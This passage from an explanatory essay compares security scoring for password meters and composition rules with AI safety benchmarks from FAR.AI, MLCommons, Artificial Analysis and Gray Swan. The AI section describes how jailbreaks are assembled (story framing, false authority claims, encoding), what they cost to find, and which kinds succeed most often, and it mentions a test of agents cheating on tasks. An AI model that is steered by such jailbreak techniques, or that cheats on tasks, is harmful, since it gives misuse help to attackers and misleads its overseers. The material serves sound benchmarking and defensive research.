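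The 44% comes from a survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use to compare how quickly patients die. Here a password "dies" when the cracker guesses it, so the 44% presumably describes how fast passwords fall as guessing goes on. Let F(g) be the share of passwords that survive g guesses when people had no feedback. Under the model, the share that survives with full feedback is F(g)^r, where r is the rate at which passwords fall with full feedback divided by the rate without feedback. If the full meter cut the rate by 44%, r is 0.56. By the time the cracker had guessed half of the passwords chosen without feedback, it would have guessed 32% of those chosen with the full meter. If the figure means that the rate was 44% higher without feedback, the share is 38%. Either would be a worthwhile improvement, but weak passwords would still be common.

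Most of the effect seems to have come from the written advice. Removing the bar but keeping the advice didn't significantly change password strength. The suggested improvements added little, and no more than 7% of people in any group adopted one exactly as offered, though some said a suggestion had given them other ideas. Nearly a third of those who saw the advice said they had learned something from it, often that capitals, digits and symbols are more useful in unexpected places.

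Under the 12-character policy, the amount of feedback had no significant effect on strength. Ur and colleagues suggested that the policy may already have produced passwords strong enough to leave little room for improvement, or that the advice may not have suited those passwords. They recommended the full meter mainly for sites with lax policies.

How strictly the meter scored passwords mattered less than it had in 2012. The medium setting filled a third of the bar for a password that would take a million guesses to crack and two thirds for one that would take a trillion. The high setting required 100 million and 10 quadrillion. Moving from medium to high brought no significant security gain under either policy. When the researchers added a more lenient, low setting, stricter scoring produced stronger passwords only under the 12-character policy, and the effect was small. Stricter scoring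 lengthened passwords under both policies, but under the lax one, the median password was a character longer at the high setting than at the low one without a significant gain in strength.

According to the researchers, the results differ from those of 2012 because people could fill the earlier strict meters by typing more characters, whereas the new meter gave little credit for predictable ones. Another possible reason is that even the medium setting was stricter than most meters on real websites. The survey answers support the explanation given above for the one-third-score meter. People with stricter bars were less likely to think the bar was accurate, less likely to think a high score was important, and more annoyed by choosing a password.

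### How much a good meter can do

The evidence for meters is stronger than the list of null results suggests. Random assignment rules out the explanation that careful people seek out sites with meters. In the 2012 experiment, the half-score meter cut the share of passwords cracked within 500 million guesses by nearly three quarters. If a site with a million accounts had the same results, the meter would protect about 152,000 of them from an attacker limited to that many guesses. The benefit went to the people with the weakest passwords, which any sensible attacker would guess first.

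That experiment is also a fair test, because the grammar used to evaluate the passwords worked quite differently from the meter's point system. A password couldn't do well against the grammar merely by having the length and symbols that earned points on the meter. Although the scoring was crude, strictness alone was enough to make much of the gain in score a gain in security too.

A more accurate meter removes some of the easy ways to get a high score with a weak password. Under the lax policy, people who saw the full 2017 meter chose passwords closer in strength to those chosen without feedback under the 12-character policy than to those chosen without feedback under the lax policy. Two days or more later, 75.0% of the people under the stricter policy could recall their password, compared with 81.3% under the lax policy. The researchers did not find that more feedback made passwords harder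 to remember, although people found it more annoying. Route Fifty reported that the 2012 experiment had likewise found no significant link between a password's strength and whether people remembered it two days later.

A meter is also cheap for a website to install, and users can ignore it. The studies that found no effect on real websites mostly involved accounts that people had little reason to protect, or meters that gave no advice. None tested the full 2017 meter on accounts that people cared about. Ur and colleagues called for a field study as the next step.

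### Study passwords and simulated crackers

The results that favour meters most come from passwords that didn't protect real accounts. Participants in the 2017 study received 55 cents for the first part and 70 cents for the second, and had to imagine that they were choosing a password for an important account, such as their main email. Renaud and colleagues object that people may invent unrealistic passwords when choosing a bad one, or forgetting it, has no consequences for them. Earlier research had found that asking people to imagine an account was a reasonable though imperfect substitute for studying important real ones. But creating the password was the main task in the 2017 study, whereas people signing up for a service usually want to do something else. The study therefore probably overstates how much attention a meter would get in ordinary use.

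A guess limit can also make a meter look more effective than it is. A fast offline attacker would pass the highest limit in the 2012 experiment within minutes and could keep going. The strict meters also pushed people towards long passwords, whose strength a single automated method tends to overestimate. In the later comparison with professional crackers, the grammar guessed only about half as many of the longest passwords as KoreLogic did. An expert might therefore crack more of the passwords created with strict meters than the table shows. The expert would also crack more of the control group's passwords, so it is unknown how much of the strict meters' advantage would remain.

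The 2017 study also used the same service to help build the meter and to test it. The researchers weighted the meter's 21 checks using guess numbers from Carnegie Mellon University's Password Guessability Service, which simulates four kinds of attack, and then used the service to measure the strength of participants' passwords. People who followed the meter's advice were avoiding patterns that the service was known to exploit, so some of the improvement may be specific to it. The overlap is only partial, since the meter also relied on its neural network, and the four simulated attacks together had kept pace with KoreLogic up to about 10 trillion guesses. But an attacker who adapts could learn from passwords that people had chosen while using the meter. If the meter became common and many people followed its advice by moving a capital letter to the middle of a word, crackers would start trying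 capitals there.

NIST warns that people write down passwords they can't remember. In the second experiment of the 2017 study, participants shown stricter meters were less likely to try to recall their password from memory alone. Across the whole study, about 15% of participants looked their password up on paper and 13% on an electronic device.

In *Learning Password Best Practices Through In-Task Instruction*, Ma, Joshi and colleagues (2026) reused the code of the 2017 meter in an experiment with 128 people. Three groups received brief, detailed or interactive advice while choosing a password, and everyone later chose another password with only a bar to guide them. In the three groups, people's second passwords satisfied between 92% and 94% of the rules they had broken the first time. The researchers recorded guessability scores, but their main outcome was compliance because they wanted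 to know whether people had learned the particular rules.

Even as a measure of learning, the figure is too high. One of the rules required at least eight characters, and the records show that everyone in the brief and detailed groups broke it. That is probably because the software flagged passwords as people typed, and every password is too short until the eighth character. Without that rule, compliance falls to 88% in the brief group and 86% in the detailed group. The control group received no advice, so the analysis had no baseline for how many people would have followed the rules anyway. Ma and colleagues also had to leave out the rule against common dictionary words, which a cracker would have tried first, because they had no word list to check the passwords against.

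## How composition rules made passwords predictable

A composition rule is a requirement on a password's form, such as a minimum length or at least one digit. Users can ignore a password meter, but a site with a composition rule rejects every password that breaks it. The rule is in effect a safety score with two values, pass and fail. How much safer it makes the site depends on how users choose passwords that pass.

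### The arithmetic behind the rules

People have trouble memorising arbitrary strings, so they often choose passwords that are easy to guess. According to NIST, online services introduced composition rules in response. The usual argument for these rules assumes a brute-force attacker. There are 26^8 possible passwords of eight lowercase letters, or about 2.1 × 10^11. If the attacker must also try capitals, digits, symbols and the space, there are 95 possible characters and 95^8 passwords, or about 6.6 × 10^15. At 10 billion guesses a second, the first search takes 21 seconds and the second nearly eight days.

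This calculation is correct only if every character is random, and people who choose random characters don't need the rule. The rule makes their passwords slightly easier to guess. A little under half of the 6.6 × 10^15 strings contain an uppercase letter, a lowercase letter, a digit and a symbol, so an attacker who knows that a site requires all four can skip the rest.

Most people start with something they can remember and change it as little as the rule allows. In NIST's example, someone who would have chosen "password" is likely to choose "Password1" if the site requires a capital letter and a digit, and "Password1!" if it also requires a symbol. When a site requires three digits, many people add "123" at the end.

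Suppose that everyone on a site takes a six-letter word from a list of 10,000, capitalises the first letter, and adds one digit and then one of ten common symbols. Every password has eight characters and includes all four character types, but only 10,000 × 10 × 10, or one million, passwords are possible. An attacker with a stolen database could try them all in a ten-thousandth of a second at the faster speed used earlier, and in 100 seconds at the slower one.

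In this example, the rule made the attacker's search 100 times longer. Without it, the same people might have typed the plain word, which an attacker would find within 10,000 guesses. The digit and the symbol each multiplied the number of guesses by ten, while the capital added nothing because the attacker knows where it is. A hundredfold increase is useful against someone guessing at a login page but almost useless against someone with the database. It is also far below the factor of about 32,000 given by the brute-force calculation.

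### Seven policies compared

Real users are less uniform than the ones in this example. In *Guess again (and again and again)* (2012), Kelley, Komanduri and colleagues analysed 12,000 passwords created under seven policies. They recruited the participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. They told most of them to imagine that their email provider had been attacked and was changing its password rules, so they needed a new password for their main account.

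The researchers calculated guess numbers with a probabilistic grammar. For their strongest attack, they trained it on public word lists, leaked passwords and 500 passwords from each group of participants, then tested it on passwords it had not seen. The table shows the results for four of the policies. The last column gives the share of passwords that the grammar could guess given unlimited time.

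| Policy | Cracked within a billion guesses | Cracked in the end |
|---|---|---|
| At least 8 characters | 40.3% | 63.0% |
| At least 8 characters, not on a list of five billion likely passwords | 2.9% | 31.0% |
| At least 8 characters, all four types, no dictionary word | 1.4% | 26.4% |
| At least 16 characters | 9.5% | 14.6% |

These results are the best evidence in favour of composition rules. Within a billion guesses, the attacker cracked 40.3% of the passwords from the policy that required only eight characters, and 1.4% of those from the policy that also required all four character types. The second policy's dictionary check, which removed everything but the letters and looked up what was left, explains part of the difference. But the attacker cracked significantly more of the passwords from another group that had the same check without the four-type requirement, so that requirement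 also added some security.

The policy requiring four character types also made people's passwords more varied. Kelley and colleagues sorted passwords by structure, the order in which letters, digits and symbols appear. Among 3,000 passwords from the eight-character policy, they found 733 structures, and the 13 most common accounted for half of the passwords. Among 3,000 from the four-type policy, they found 1,598 structures, and the 180 most common accounted for half. Many people must have done something less obvious than adding a digit and a symbol to a capitalised word.

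Which policy is best depends on how many guesses the attacker can make. The four-type policy did better than the 16-character one at a billion guesses and worse at a trillion, although NIST's old entropy formula gives both policies the same 30 bits. Some people reach 16 characters in ways that even a weak attacker can guess, and the rest choose passwords that are very hard to crack. The long passwords may also have had an unfair advantage, because few sites required 16 characters at the time and so nobody had designed cracking programs for them. When the professional crackers at KoreLogic later attacked passwords from similar policies, the long passwords still did better, but by a smaller margin. *Can Long Passwords Be Secure and Usable?* (2014), an experiment with 8,143 participants and eight policies, also found that some policies based on length did better than the traditional one.

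The result for the list of five billion likely passwords may depend on the choice of attacker, because the researchers generated the list with the same kind of grammar that they then used to guess passwords. The list would therefore have banned many of the attacker's early guesses, and a cracker that worked differently might have found more of the remaining passwords within a billion tries.

#### What the rules cost users

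*Of Passwords and People* (Komanduri, Egelman and colleagues, 2011) used a large part of the same data to study how people coped with the policies. More secure policies were generally harder to use, but the 16-character policy was an exception. According to Ur and colleagues' summary, people who had to choose 16 characters needed fewer attempts and were less likely to reuse an existing password than people who had to include all four character types.

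Kelley and colleagues report that 52% of people under the four-type policy who returned for the second part of the study had written down or stored their password, compared with at most 37% under any other policy. They also surveyed 280 people at Carnegie Mellon University, whose email system had the same rules, and 59% said they wrote their password down. The similar figures suggest that the experiment reproduced this behaviour fairly well. A note in a drawer at home may be a reasonable risk, since a remote attacker can't read it, but an unprotected file on a shared computer is more dangerous.

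### Required symbols and voluntary ones

People in the other groups happened to choose 206 passwords that met all the requirements of the four-type policy. Kelley and colleagues compared these with 1,000 passwords created under the policy. For this test, they gave the grammar extra training on leaked passwords that satisfied the rules. It cracked 40.9% of the passwords created under the policy and 25.8% of the voluntary ones. Within a billion guesses, the shares were 6.8% and 0.5%.

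The passwords had passed the same test, so the difference must come from the people who chose them or from how they chose them. People who use a capital, a digit and a symbol without being told to are probably more careful than average. Their passwords were also more varied, with the equivalent of 913 structures per thousand, compared with 618 under the policy. The long passwords from the 16-character group don't explain the result, because leaving them out hardly changed it.

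On a site without rules, a symbol in a password is a fairly good sign that its owner took care. Once the site requires a symbol, careless people use one too, so a symbol becomes much weaker evidence of care. This is a small case of Goodhart's law, and it can happen without anyone having bad intentions. Tests that take leaked passwords and sort them afterwards by whether they meet a rule, such as the RockYou test, therefore probably overestimate how much requiring the rule would strengthen passwords.

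### What attackers learn from a rule

An attacker can read a site's composition rules by opening an account. They can learn how people usually comply with those rules from the examples in leaked password databases.

To measure how much examples help, Kelley and colleagues began with a grammar trained on ordinary word lists and leaked passwords, then added a commercial cracking dictionary and 500 passwords from each of their own groups. These additions raised the number of passwords cracked by an average of 96% against the three strongest policies (the last three in the table above). The gains against the weaker policies were smaller, and most were not statistically significant.

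They also tried training the grammar on up to 2,500 passwords from the policy under attack. For the policy that required only eight characters, the share cracked stayed at 61% to 62%, presumably because the public lists already contained plenty of similar passwords. For the four-type policy, each additional 500 examples reduced the number of uncracked passwords by about 2%, although the benefit had nearly disappeared by the last 500.

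Part of the protection from a new rule comes from its novelty, because attackers have seen few passwords created under it. They crack more once some of those passwords leak. In the main experiment, 1.4% of four-type passwords were cracked within a billion guesses, but this rose to 6.8% when the grammar had extra training on passwords that met the rule.

The rule still helped. Even with the extra training, the grammar eventually cracked 40.9% of the four-type passwords, compared with 61% to 62% of those created under the plain eight-character policy. But the size of the advantage depends on what the attacker has learned, so a site that tested its rule only against an untrained attacker would overestimate its protection.

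### Forced changes

Many organisations also made people change their passwords every few months. When computers were slower, cracking a stolen password could take months, so a regular change might make the password useless before the thief cracked it. A change was also supposed to lock out anyone who already had the password.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter (2010), in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration*, tested how well forced password changes keep out an attacker who knows an old password. They studied 10,374 closed accounts at the University of North Carolina, where people had to change their password every three months and couldn't reuse one for a year. A password needed at least eight characters, including a letter, a digit and a symbol. The university gave the researchers between 4 and 15 successive passwords for each account, in scrambled form. The researchers cracked 31,075 of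 the 51,141 passwords. For 7,752 accounts, this gave them an old password from which they could try to guess a later one.

Their simulated attacker knew the old password and tried small alterations to it, such as changing "tar!heel1" to "tar!heel2". It learned from some of the accounts which alterations were most common and tried those first on the others. With the largest search, it found 41% of the later passwords, in less than three seconds each on average. To make that many guesses, an attacker would need the stolen database or a file encrypted with the new password. But the 50 most productive alterations alone found the new password for 17% of accounts, in fewer than five guesses on average, so a login page that locks after a handful of failures would stop few of these attacks.

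The habit also persisted. Among people who had already made a new password by altering an old one in these ways, the attacker found 63% of their later passwords.

Zhang and colleagues then divided the accounts into five equal groups by the average strength of their passwords, measured with NIST's entropy formula. The attacker succeeded against 54% of the weakest group, 22% of the next, and 40% to 44% of each of the three strongest. The researchers cautiously suggest that people who put effort into inventing a good password are unwilling to do it again three months later. If they are right, strict composition rules make forced changes less useful. An ordinary meter wouldn't detect the problem, because it rates the new password without comparing it with the old one.

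The 41% probably overstates the problem for the university as a whole. The researchers could include an account only if they had cracked one of its earlier passwords, so people with very strong passwords are missing. If the attack had failed on every account they left out, the figure would be about 31%. Because they had no similar site without forced changes, they also couldn't tell whether the policy had led people to choose weaker passwords in the first place. The forced change stopped this attacker, who knew an old password, in about 60% of the accounts tested, but an organisation that imposes a change four times a year would want it to stop more. A forced change also does nothing about an intruder who does all the damage on the first day.

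### NIST's reversal

NIST's early guideline did much to spread composition rules, because many public and private organisations based their password policies on it. Route Fifty's *How strong is your password?* (2005) presented the guideline's entropy formulas as a way for readers to improve their passwords. NIST's warnings about the method had much less influence.

Security may not have been the main reason some organisations kept strict rules. Kelley and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the strictest policies often belonged to organisations that didn't have to compete for customers, rather than those with the most to protect. By 2016, when Zhang-Kennedy, Chiasson and van Oorschot reviewed the research in *Revisiting Password Rules*, there was evidence against much of the standard advice, including the advice to change passwords regularly.

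In 2017, NIST reversed its position and advised that sites "SHOULD NOT impose other composition rules", meaning any rules beyond a minimum length and a check against a list of bad passwords. It also advised against regular password changes without evidence of a compromise. NIST explained that complex rules had in practice "made it easier for the bad guy" and that they lead people to choose predictable passwords, reuse them or save them in spreadsheets.

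That last claim is stronger than the experiments support. In the 2012 study, passwords created under the four-type policy were much harder to guess than those created with only a minimum length. The evidence shows that the rules gave less protection than their formula predicted, lost some of it as attackers learned, and put a heavy burden on users. The security writer Bruce Schneier is closer to this view in *Changes in Password Best Practices* (2017), his summary of the revision, where he objects that complexity rules make passwords harder to remember and to type, and "don't help that much". A symbol requirement may well be better than no requirement at all, so the case for dropping it depends on having something better to replace it.

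The wording now in force, in NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), is firmer: "Verifiers and CSPs SHALL NOT impose other composition rules". A verifier is the service that checks a password, and a CSP (credential service provider) is the organisation that manages the account. NIST uses "should not" to discourage a practice and "shall not" to prohibit it for anyone who wants to conform to the guideline. The guidelines now also prohibit regular forced changes, although a site must still require a new password if there is evidence that someone has compromised the old one.

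Three measures replace the old rules. A password must have at least 15 characters if it alone protects an account, or eight if the user also needs a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The site must limit the number of failed logins. It must also compare each new password with a blocklist of common, expected or compromised passwords, and tell the user why it rejects one.

NIST says that very large blocklists add little, because the list only has to block the passwords an attacker would try before reaching the login limit. Kelley and colleagues had concluded that a large list was much more effective than a standard dictionary, but they were measuring resistance to a different attacker, one who has stolen the database and can make trillions of guesses. To resist that attacker, NIST relies on the length requirement and on scrambling methods that make each guess take more computation.

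People can also meet the new requirements in predictable ways. Sites must compare the whole password with the blocklist, not the words inside it, so a small change to a banned password may get it accepted. To discourage such changes, NIST requires sites to help people choose a strong password, particularly after a rejection. A minimum length is also a composition rule, and some people will meet it by typing a short password twice. In the 2012 experiment, the attacker guessed 9.5% of the 16-character passwords within a billion tries. A blocklist might remove the most obvious of these, but none of the seven policies in that experiment combined a long minimum with a blocklist. When attackers' habits change, a site can at least add entries to its blocklist without asking every user to learn a new rule.

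## How AI safety scores define their attacker

Scoring an AI model's safeguards takes more decisions than scoring a password, which researchers can do by running a cracking program and counting its guesses. Testers have to choose the harmful requests, the jailbreaks to apply to them, how many messages the attacker may send, and whether the attacker can learn from the model's replies. Four organisations published such scores in the second half of 2026, and each assumed a different attacker.

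Two earlier benchmarks, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, gave researchers fixed sets of harmful requests for comparing attacks and models. Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard began with *HELM Safety*, in which Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues combined HarmBench with four other tests to compare 24 models. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench* page, the original test applies 16 attack methods to its requests, but the leaderboard sends the requests with no attack. The same requests can therefore give a model two HarmBench scores, only one of which assumes an attacker.

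### A toolkit of 67 building blocks

In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) describe the tests behind the ranking that FAR.AI launched in July. They tested four closed models through the paid interfaces that developers offer to programmers: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5. They assume an attacker who can send messages and read the replies but can't see inside the model.

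This attacker also has a program that assembles jailbreaks from 67 building blocks, most of which the researchers collected from papers, code repositories, forums and chat groups. Twenty-three are core techniques that carry the harmful request, for example by making it part of a story. Another 21 add something around the request, such as a false claim of authority, and 17 change its form, for example by encoding it. The last six are follow-up messages with fixed wording. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways. The researchers rewrote most of the techniques so that a model couldn't do well just by recognising the widely shared versions, which they expected developers to have blocked.

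The tests covered 1,000 random combinations and 500 assembled by an experienced red-teamer, a person who attacks systems to find their weaknesses. The test set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. The harmful purpose is plain in half of the requests. The other half are for technical details that have little legitimate use, because an attacker can often disguise a harmful request by leaving out its purpose.

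A jailbreak counts as universal if it succeeds on at least 75% of a domain's requests, or 54 of the 72. Trying every jailbreak on every request for all four models would have taken more than two million attempts, so the researchers tested in stages. They first tried each jailbreak on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where it succeeded on fewer than four. The remaining jailbreaks had to succeed on at least half of 24 new requests before the researchers ran them on all 72. This probably missed few universal jailbreaks, since one that works 75% of the time would fail the first stage only about 3% of the time. The automated judges were a larger source of missed successes.

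| Model | Universal among 1,000 random jailbreaks | Universal among 500 expert jailbreaks | Average cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The table counts jailbreaks that were universal in at least one domain. A zero means that no jailbreak reached the 75% threshold in any domain, so a model that complied with 70% of requests under every one of the 1,500 jailbreaks would get a zero.

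The leaderboard scores a developer's whole service, including any filters outside the model. When the researchers sent the 360 requests without a jailbreak, Anthropic's service blocked all of them before Claude Fable 5 wrote anything. The services for Grok and Gemini each blocked at least 80% of the biological requests before the model responded, and biology was the only domain where random search found no universal jailbreak against either model. Other defences can also work. OpenAI's service let nearly all the chemical requests through to GPT-5.6 Sol, and the researchers still found no universal jailbreak in that domain.

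They also tested three older models. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 had no universal jailbreaks either. In biology, ten of the expert's jailbreaks were universal against Grok 4.3, and none were against Grok 4.5. But in the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more.

### Random search and expert search

The expert tried half as many jailbreaks as the random search but found far more that worked. Against Grok 4.5, 77% of the expert's jailbreaks were universal, about 12 times the random search's 6.3%. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 46% of the expert's were universal, about 26 times the random search's 1.8%.

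The expert used the same building blocks and gave each of the 23 core techniques an equal share of the 500 jailbreaks. The expert's advantage came from knowing from experience what to add to each technique. They regularly included blocks with a good record and left out those that seemed unlikely to help, some of which turned out to make random jailbreaks slightly less successful. Skill made a similar difference with the password cracker Hashcat, which did far better with an experienced user's rules than with its defaults.

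Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weak points more effectively rather than finding new kinds of weakness. The ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini came out in almost the same order in both searches (rank correlation 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the expert had to use the same 67 blocks, which left little chance of finding a different kind of weakness. The expert also didn't tailor jailbreaks to a particular model or domain. Someone free to do that, or to invent new techniques, would probably find more.

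Neither search adapts to its target. FAR.AI left out adaptive attacks, which it calls dynamic, because searching against a live model is affordable for a few requests but not for hundreds of jailbreaks across the full set. Some of the tested jailbreaks include a second message, but its wording doesn't depend on the model's reply. FAR.AI acknowledges that dynamic attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks tend to stop making progress. The exclusion therefore matters most for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

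### What it costs to find a jailbreak

FAR.AI expresses these results as a price. For Grok and Gemini, the price in the table is the amount spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. These prices imply totals of about $3,700 for Grok and $5,000 for Gemini. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* gives a lower price, $24, for Grok's cyber domain alone.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, so Timm and colleagues also model a search that stops at the first success. The attacker takes combinations in random order, tries each on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. Any combination that passes goes on to a full test of 103 requests, enough to be fairly sure that it works at least three quarters of the time. The expected cost is

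c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (N / W) × D

where c is the average price of one attempt, s is the share of combinations that pass the first check, N is the number of combinations in the pool, and W is the number expected to pass both checks. The bracket gives the average number of attempts per combination, and N / W is how many combinations the attacker can expect to go through. D is an adjustment that raises the cost when the successful combinations are near copies of one another.

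Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents and, of 1,000 combinations, 50 pass the first check and 20 pass both. The attacker makes an average of 12.75 attempts per combination and goes through 50 combinations, so the search costs about $32 if D is 1. An attacker who skipped the first check and ran the full test on every combination would pay about $258.

With the researchers' data, the model puts the cost of breaking Grok at $102–$206, depending on the domain, and of breaking Gemini at $307–$581. These ranges leave out biology, where random search found nothing. Without the first check, the costs rise to $719–$954 for Grok and $1,900–$6,200 for Gemini. Grok remained cheaper to break than Gemini under every variation of the assumptions that the researchers tried.

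The order of the domains is less stable. Cyber is Grok's cheapest domain by the simple average, at $24, but in the search model it is the most expensive of the four that random search broke, at $206. The adjustment for near copies may be part of the reason, but it is open to question, because an attacker who tries combinations in random order will reach the first success just as soon whether or not the successes are similar. Their similarity matters more to the developer, who may be able to block several of them with one repair.

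#### The price when nothing works

If no combination succeeds, W is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. In that case, the researchers use a statistical shortcut called the rule of three. If 3 in every 1,000 possible combinations were universal, a random sample of 1,000 would miss all of them only about 5% of the time. The researchers therefore treat 3 as the highest plausible value of W, which gives a minimum cost of $14,200.

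This minimum reflects the size of the search more than the strength of the safeguards. It is the same for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in every domain, and for Grok and Gemini in biology. Trying twice as many random combinations without success would have roughly doubled it. The minimum also applies to average spending, so a lucky attacker could pay much less. It holds only for random search with FAR.AI's toolkit, not for an attacker who uses other techniques or adapts.

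FAR.AI reports that the cost of breaking a model varied by more than a hundredfold, but this compares the simple average of $58 with a minimum from the search model. If both figures come from the search model, breaking the strongest models costs at least 69 to 139 times as much as breaking Grok, depending on the domain, and at least 24 to 46 times as much as breaking Gemini. The true ratios could be far higher, because nobody knows what a universal jailbreak for the two strongest models would cost, or whether the toolkit can produce one.

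All these prices cover only the charges for using the models. They leave out the attacker's time, the work of building a toolkit, and the risk that a developer notices and closes the account. Timm and colleagues recommend using them to compare models, not to estimate what a real attacker would pay.

### The same request with and without a jailbreak

MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, published version 1.0 of its jailbreak test in October 2026. The test's main measure is how much worse a system behaves when a known jailbreak is added to a harmful request.

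*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* covers eight open-weight models, which anyone can download, ranging from small ones such as Google's Gemma 3N to large ones such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B. The assumed attacker sends a single text message and can't see or change the model's parameters. This understates what a real attacker could do, since they could download one of these models and retrain it to stop refusing.

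The researchers took twelve jailbreaks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and reported results for eleven because the judge couldn't handle the other. They tuned each jailbreak by trying different settings on three models and keeping the settings that worked best. Only one of those models, a small Qwen model, is also in the ranking. Its result may look worse than it should because the jailbreaks were tuned on it.

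The test uses 264 harmful requests, called seeds, with 24 in each of eleven hazard categories. To choose them, the researchers ran about 12,000 public practice prompts on 12 systems and kept those that at least two systems had answered unsafely. From these, they took the 75 in each category that the largest number of systems had answered safely. Two reviewers then picked 24 short, clear requests from each group. Because most systems had answered the chosen requests safely, a jailbreak could turn many safe answers unsafe. A random selection of prompts might have shown a smaller effect.

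The headline measure is the Resilience Gap:

Resilience Gap = share of safe responses without a jailbreak − share of safe responses with one.

Across all eight systems, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% without a jailbreak to 18.65% with one, a gap of 7.57 percentage points. The average gap was about 21 points for the three smaller systems, while three of the five larger ones gave fewer unsafe responses with jailbreaks than without. An earlier version of the benchmark found a gap of 19.8 points. It used different systems, requests, attacks and judges, and MLCommons warns against reading the smaller gap as progress.

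A system can have a small gap and still be unsafe. A system whose safe responses fall from 60% to 55% under attack has a gap of only 5 points, but it is much more likely to give an attacker what they want than one whose safe responses fall from 95% to 80%, a gap of 15 points. MLCommons therefore grades systems on their unsafe responses under attack and publishes the gap alongside the grade.

| Hazard | Unsafe without a jailbreak | Unsafe with a jailbreak | Gap in percentage points |
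|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual property | 14.06% | 22.66% | 8.60 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The largest gaps are in the categories where systems were safest without a jailbreak. With jailbreaks, the rates for all eleven categories lie between 14.78% and 22.66%, so a system's near-perfect record on plain requests about violent crime is a poor guide to how it will respond to an attacker. Each category's rate without a jailbreak is also based on only 192 responses (24 requests to each of eight systems), so the 1.56% for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers.

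The overall figure of 18.65% is an average over the jailbreaks, which assumes the attacker doesn't know which ones work best. Role-play and templates produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and jailbreaks that put the request inside a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. Encoding, direct commands to ignore the rules, and small alterations to the text did so 12.0% to 14.9% of the time. MLCommons keeps the jailbreaks secret but publishes these averages. An attacker who has read them could start with role-play and expect to succeed nearly twice as often as the overall figure suggests.

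### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

A model that refused every request would be useless, but it would get a perfect score from FAR.AI, and no jailbreak could make its responses less safe in the MLCommons test. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, therefore also counts helpfulness in the Safety Index it launched on 1 December (*Toward a safer future*, 2026). The index combines the share of harmful requests that a model refuses with the share of harmless requests that it answers, and gives more weight to refusals.

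Suppose the index were an average in which refusals count double. A model that refused everything would score 67 out of 100. One that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 90% of harmless ones would score 90. If that model began to answer 99% of harmless requests, its score would rise to 93. Users would benefit, but the model would be no better at resisting attack, so this would be a score gain without a security gain. For anyone worried about misuse, the refusal rate for harmful requests is more useful on its own.

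The index combines five tests, four of them adapted from the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. Artificial Analysis developed the fifth, which checks whether models still refuse requests that use common adversarial techniques. The company plans to add more sophisticated techniques later. The assumed attacker is therefore someone who asks directly or uses common techniques.

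The company tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models on its own computers without safety filters. A closed model's score can therefore include the effect of its developer's filters, while an open-weight model's score depends on its training alone. The comparison is uneven but realistic, because someone who downloads a model to misuse it is unlikely to add a filter.

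The first version covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use, including cyberattacks, child abuse, self-harm and mass-casualty weapons. The company left out bias and manipulation because the right response is often a matter of judgment, and data privacy because it depends heavily on context.

### Attacks collected from contests

Gray Swan, an AI security company, gets the attacks for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from people who compete to break AI models. It launched the tracker on 1 December (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Since September 2024, Gray Swan has held 19 public contests, hidden the models' names from participants and paid out more than $1 million in prizes. The new version of its contest, announced in October, offers $300,000 for ways to jailbreak models from leading companies (Kahn, 2026, *AI security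 company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*).

People in a contest are fully adaptive attackers because they can read a refusal, change their approach and try again. The benchmarks that Gray Swan builds from their work are probably less adaptive. The company runs each new model on a private set of test items, and an attack that someone refined against one model in a contest presumably stays the same when it is used on a later model. The later model might resist it for reasons that have little to do with general robustness, such as a change in how it processes unusual formatting.

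Two of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measure how well safeguards hold when an attacker wants help with chemical or biological weapons. The attacks may take one message or several, and the published number is the chance that the safeguards break within one attempt. The November 2026 reports include these results:

| Model | Chemical misuse | Biological misuse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
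| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

The tracker also includes tests without an attacker, such as one that measures how often an AI agent cheats on an ordinary task. Readers interested in resistance to misuse have to look at the individual benchmarks.

Gray Swan also publishes the contest results. From 16 to 27 November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and broke a model's safeguards 157,308 times (2.8% of attempts). The success rate ranged from 0.3% against GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If participants had divided their attempts evenly among the models, they would still have broken GPT-6.1 Terra's safeguards several hundred times.

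An average over all participants is a poor measure of how well the best of them did. Only 1,179 people, about a quarter of participants, broke any model, and they averaged 133 breaks each. Counting every message as an attempt also lowers the success rate. Someone who uses four messages to set up an attack and succeeds with the fifth has a success rate of 20%, even if the same approach works every time.

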